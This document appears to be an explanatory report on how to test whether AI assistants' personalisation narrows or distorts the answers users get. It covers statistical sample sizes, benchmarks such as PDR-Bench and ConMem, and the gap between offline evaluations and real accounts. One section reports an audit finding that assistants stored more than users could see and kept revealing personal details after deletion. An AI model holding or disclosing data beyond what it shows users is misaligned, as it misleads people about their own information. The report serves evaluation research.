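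The audit could detect personalisation but couldn't rule it out, because it covered a limited set of queries and habits, and a month of scripted clicking produces much less history than a real person has. The real users' Google searches also used an unencrypted connection, on which Google switched off some personalisation, so the 11.7-point figure may be too low. The researchers compared web addresses, not page contents, and did not assess whether the personalised results were better, worse or narrower than the others.

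The method still works, but assistants are much noisier. In a pilot test, two identical browsers got almost the same set of Google results (average Jaccard index 0.998), although the order varied. The sources that AI search engines cite for a repeated question overlap less than half as much by the same measure. A test of an assistant therefore needs many pairs of identical accounts, whereas one pair was informative in 2013.

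### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an assistant cites a certain kind of source in 20 per cent of its answers without a profile, and the tester wants to be able to detect a rise to 26 per cent. Two choices determine the number of answers. At the 5 per cent significance level, the test will report a difference 5 per cent of the time when none exists. With 80 per cent power, it will detect a real difference of this size 80 per cent of the time. The number of independent answers for each condition is

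*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two citation rates. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.192) / 0.0036, or about 770. Detecting a rise to 23 per cent would take about 2,900, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, since some questions attract certain sources whatever the profile. If *m* is the number of answers to each question and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1, the answers are worth only

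*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, asking 10 questions 77 times each is worth about 90 independent answers, while asking 77 questions 10 times each is worth about 405. The same applies to people, so a thousand answers from one person's account show what happens to that person.

Matched pairs can reduce the sample a test needs. The tester asks the same question with and without the profile, keeps everything else the same, and looks at the pairs in which the outcome changed. Suppose a source appears in both answers in 16 per cent of pairs, only with the profile in 10 per cent, and only without it in 4 per cent. The source is then cited in 26 per cent of answers with the profile and 20 per cent without it, and about 300 pairs are enough to detect the difference. If the two answers in a pair were no more alike than answers to different questions, matching would not help,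 and the tester would need about 770 pairs.

Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) compared AI financial agents with three different personas under three conditions: no added text, a standard investment disclaimer as a placebo, and a memory. The memory changed behaviour about ten times as much as the placebo, but in different directions for different personas. When the results were pooled across personas, the difference between memory and placebo was not significant (*p* = 0.72). A profile could likewise narrow the results of people with common tastes and widen those of people with rare ones, so a report should show the effect on each user.

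Detecting an effect on an individual user requires enough runs for that user. *FinPersona-Bench* had five runs per persona. Five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in sixteen, so its test could not have reached significance at the 5 per cent level for any one persona.

A full test also makes many comparisons. Comparing each of six conditions with a no-profile condition on four measures takes 24 tests. If the profile had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 71 per cent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. In the earlier example, that raises the number of answers needed per condition from 770 to about 1,500. Naming one or two main comparisons before collecting data, and treating the others as leads for a later test, requires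 fewer answers.

### Measuring accuracy alongside breadth

An assistant that ignored its users' profiles would pass any test of narrowing and would also do well on general-knowledge questions. It would do badly only on questions that depend on the user, such as which medicines are safe to take with the ones they already use. A tester therefore needs both kinds of question, as in PFQABench, and should report accuracy on each alongside the measures of breadth.

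A third kind of question involves a change in the situation. In an example from *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague's farewell dinner, and the assistant wrongly stores that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, it removes the beef dishes when the user wants a steakhouse for their own birthday. The paper's method writes three questions about a memory to decide whether the assistant should keep it: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where the person, time or purpose has changed.

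A model answers each question with and without the memory. A judge picks the better answer without being told which one used the memory, and a separate check tests whether the memory caused the difference. This second check is useful because one answer may be better by luck. The resulting decisions about which memories to keep matched people's own choices in 75.2 per cent of 1,079 cases, a small improvement on the 72.2 per cent that keeping every memory would have matched. The model answered each question only once with the memory and once without, so a single lucky answer could still mislead the judge.

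### What PDR-Bench scores and what it leaves out

The test that comes closest to scoring everything at once is PDR-Bench, which Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Personalized Deep Research*. Twenty-five volunteers described themselves and chose tasks that mattered to them from a list of 50, in fields such as health care and financial planning. A committee refined the choices into 250 pairs of person and task. AI systems then wrote a research report for 150 of the pairs, and the test gave each report three scores out of ten:

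- **Personalisation.** A language model reads the task and the person's description and writes criteria for how well a report fits their goals, covers the right content, suits them in presentation and gives them something to act on. Another model applies the criteria.
- **Quality.** The same procedure covers depth, logic and clarity, without regard to the person.
- **Reliability.** This is the average of two figures: the share of cited claims that their sources support, and the share of all claims that have a citation.

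For example, if a report makes 40 factual claims, cites a source for 36, and the sources support 30 of those, its reliability score is the average of 8.3 (30 of 36) and 9.0 (36 of 40), or about 8.7. The report would get the same score if all 36 citations led to one website.

The overall score is the plain average of the three, so a high score on one can hide a very low score on another. The open-source system OAgents had the highest overall score, 6.64, although its sources supported fewer than 40 per cent of its cited claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored 6.58, and its sources supported 84 per cent.

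None of the scores counts the sources, options or viewpoints in a report. The personalisation criteria come from the person's description, so a report can leave out a subject the description never mentions without lowering its personalisation score. The quality score might penalise a thin report, but it isn't based on a list of what the report should cover. The evaluation by Li and colleagues has the same gap.

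PDR-Bench could be used to measure narrowing with little extra work. Liang and colleagues already ran some systems with the task alone, with the task and the person's conversations, and with the task and the full description of the person. Across these three conditions, the personalisation score for OAgents rose from 6.17 to 6.53 to 6.78. Counting the distinct sources and subtopics in the same reports would show whether breadth fell as the score rose.

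### When models judge for people

PDR-Bench relies on GPT-5 to judge personalisation and quality. When people scored reports on 15 of the tasks, GPT-5 agreed with them about which of two reports was better on a given criterion only 43 per cent of the time, the best result of the three models tried. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so this is poor agreement unless many comparisons were ties. Yoon and Lee, who tested their query-rewriting method on PDR-Bench, note that their scores may be biased because they used one model both to write the list of personal factors a request should mention and to find those factors in the finished requests.

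Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language technology. All of them relied on existing data or simulated users, and only two also studied real users of the system. To test this reliance on existing data and simulated users, the researchers then evaluated their own tool, MyScholarQA, both with and without real users.

MyScholarQA did well in the automatic evaluation, which used invented users and 16 measures. A model that saw an invented user's papers preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90 per cent of the time. In an early trial, however, five real researchers liked the two kinds about equally. Later interviews with 21 researchers produced 1,044 judgements, and their reasons for disliking an output included nine common errors that none of the automatic measures had detected.

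| Part of the system | Error | Share of disliked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Wrong terms for the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Claim true of only some of the user's work | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit common to the whole field | 12.8% |
| Profile | False contrast ("you are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Suggested action | Too specific, restricting what the report covers | 43.8% |
| Suggested action | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
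| Report | Too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of the requested action ignored | 22.8% |

Four models could not predict these dislikes, even when given a description of each error. The researchers matched every disliked output with two that the same person had liked, so always answering "satisfied" was right two times out of three, and no model did better. The study that trained a model on people's own preferences between answers suggests that a model trained on many users' choices might.

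Users can't notice that an option is missing if they have never seen it, so a tester can merge the options from every condition into one shuffled list and ask the user which ones they would seriously consider. The user's choices give a direct estimate of the useful set *U* because only the user knows their present needs. The shuffled list also hides which condition produced each option.

### Standard tests and real accounts

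Companies usually test models by sending questions to a version with no memory. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examines how well this predicts what users get. The researchers asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. Nine prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and companies. The other four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user data.

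The real accounts gave more varied recommendations than the model without user data on all nine questions. When asked to recommend companies, the model without user data included Tesla in 93 per cent of answers and Patagonia in 91 per cent, compared with 35 and 37 per cent in the real accounts. This variety is between users, and each person asked only once, so the study can't show whether any individual would have received a narrower selection over repeated attempts.

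Personalisation may not explain the whole difference either, because a consumer app gives the model instructions and tools that a bare request lacks. The study had no unpersonalised condition within the app, which an unpersonalised chat from each participant's account would have provided.

The researchers also tried three ways of imitating a user: adding a random conversation history, past conversations relevant to the question, or a written profile. The profile usually produced more variety than the real accounts did. Tests that give a model an invented profile with every question may therefore exaggerate how much real answers differ from person to person.

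Accuracy also depended on the simulated user, with scores on 514 knowledge questions varying by about 3.7 points across ten users. That was the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking. On 23 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a random history gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten attempts without user data.

### What outsiders can test in commercial products

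ChatGPT has a built-in control for testing personalisation. According to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*, users can choose between an unpersonalised temporary chat, which does not use memory, custom instructions or plugins, and a personalised one, which can use all three. Neither creates or updates memories while the chat stays temporary, so a tester can repeat a question many times without changing the profile.

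To isolate the effect of memory, the tester should remove any custom instructions and plugins, because the unpersonalised setting turns those off too. Personalised and unpersonalised chats should run from the same place, because location can affect a search without memory. Even with these controls, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations.

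The placebo and reversed-preference conditions require separate accounts with scripted histories that differ in one respect. Editing a single account is less reliable. OpenAI cautions that deletions and memory updates can take time to have an effect, and *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, found that they may be incomplete. The audit used conversations between each assistant and two invented people with unusual personal details, so an assistant that repeated a detail had almost certainly remembered it rather than guessed it.

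The memory users could see contained about 20 per cent less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details, though far fewer. A new account is therefore a safer no-profile control than a cleared one. Testers also need several accounts for each condition, because an assistant that writes its own summaries may produce different profiles from identical conversations.

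Outsiders can see the answer, its citations and sometimes part of the search, but usually not every query, the results the model read but didn't cite, or the exact text of the profile in the model's context. They also can't make a commercial assistant use the profile when it writes the answer but not when it searches. They could run that test in an open system such as TRACE, but the result might not hold for ChatGPT or AI Mode.

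The company can see all of this, and it can also run an experiment that outsiders can't. It could withhold the profile from a small random group of consenting users for six months, then compare the range and accuracy of the answers they get with those everyone else gets. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies to help outsiders by explaining how personalisation works and sharing anonymised profiles, or synthetic ones that resemble the real population.

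### What a credible report should publish

- The main comparisons, chosen before the test began, and every other comparison the tester made.
- The questions, including any the tester dropped and the reason for dropping them.
- The product or model version, dates, locations and settings.
- The text of each profile and placebo, anonymised if it describes a real person.
- The number of users, accounts, questions and repetitions.
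- The difference between identical runs, next to each difference between conditions.
- Breadth at two or more levels of detail, with the number of options held constant.
- Accuracy on questions that depend on the user and, separately, on questions that don't.
- The queries, search results, citations and answers, with a note of any the tester couldn't see.
- Who or what judged usefulness, and how often the judges agreed with the users themselves.
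- The results for individual users, including how many saw a wider range with the profile.
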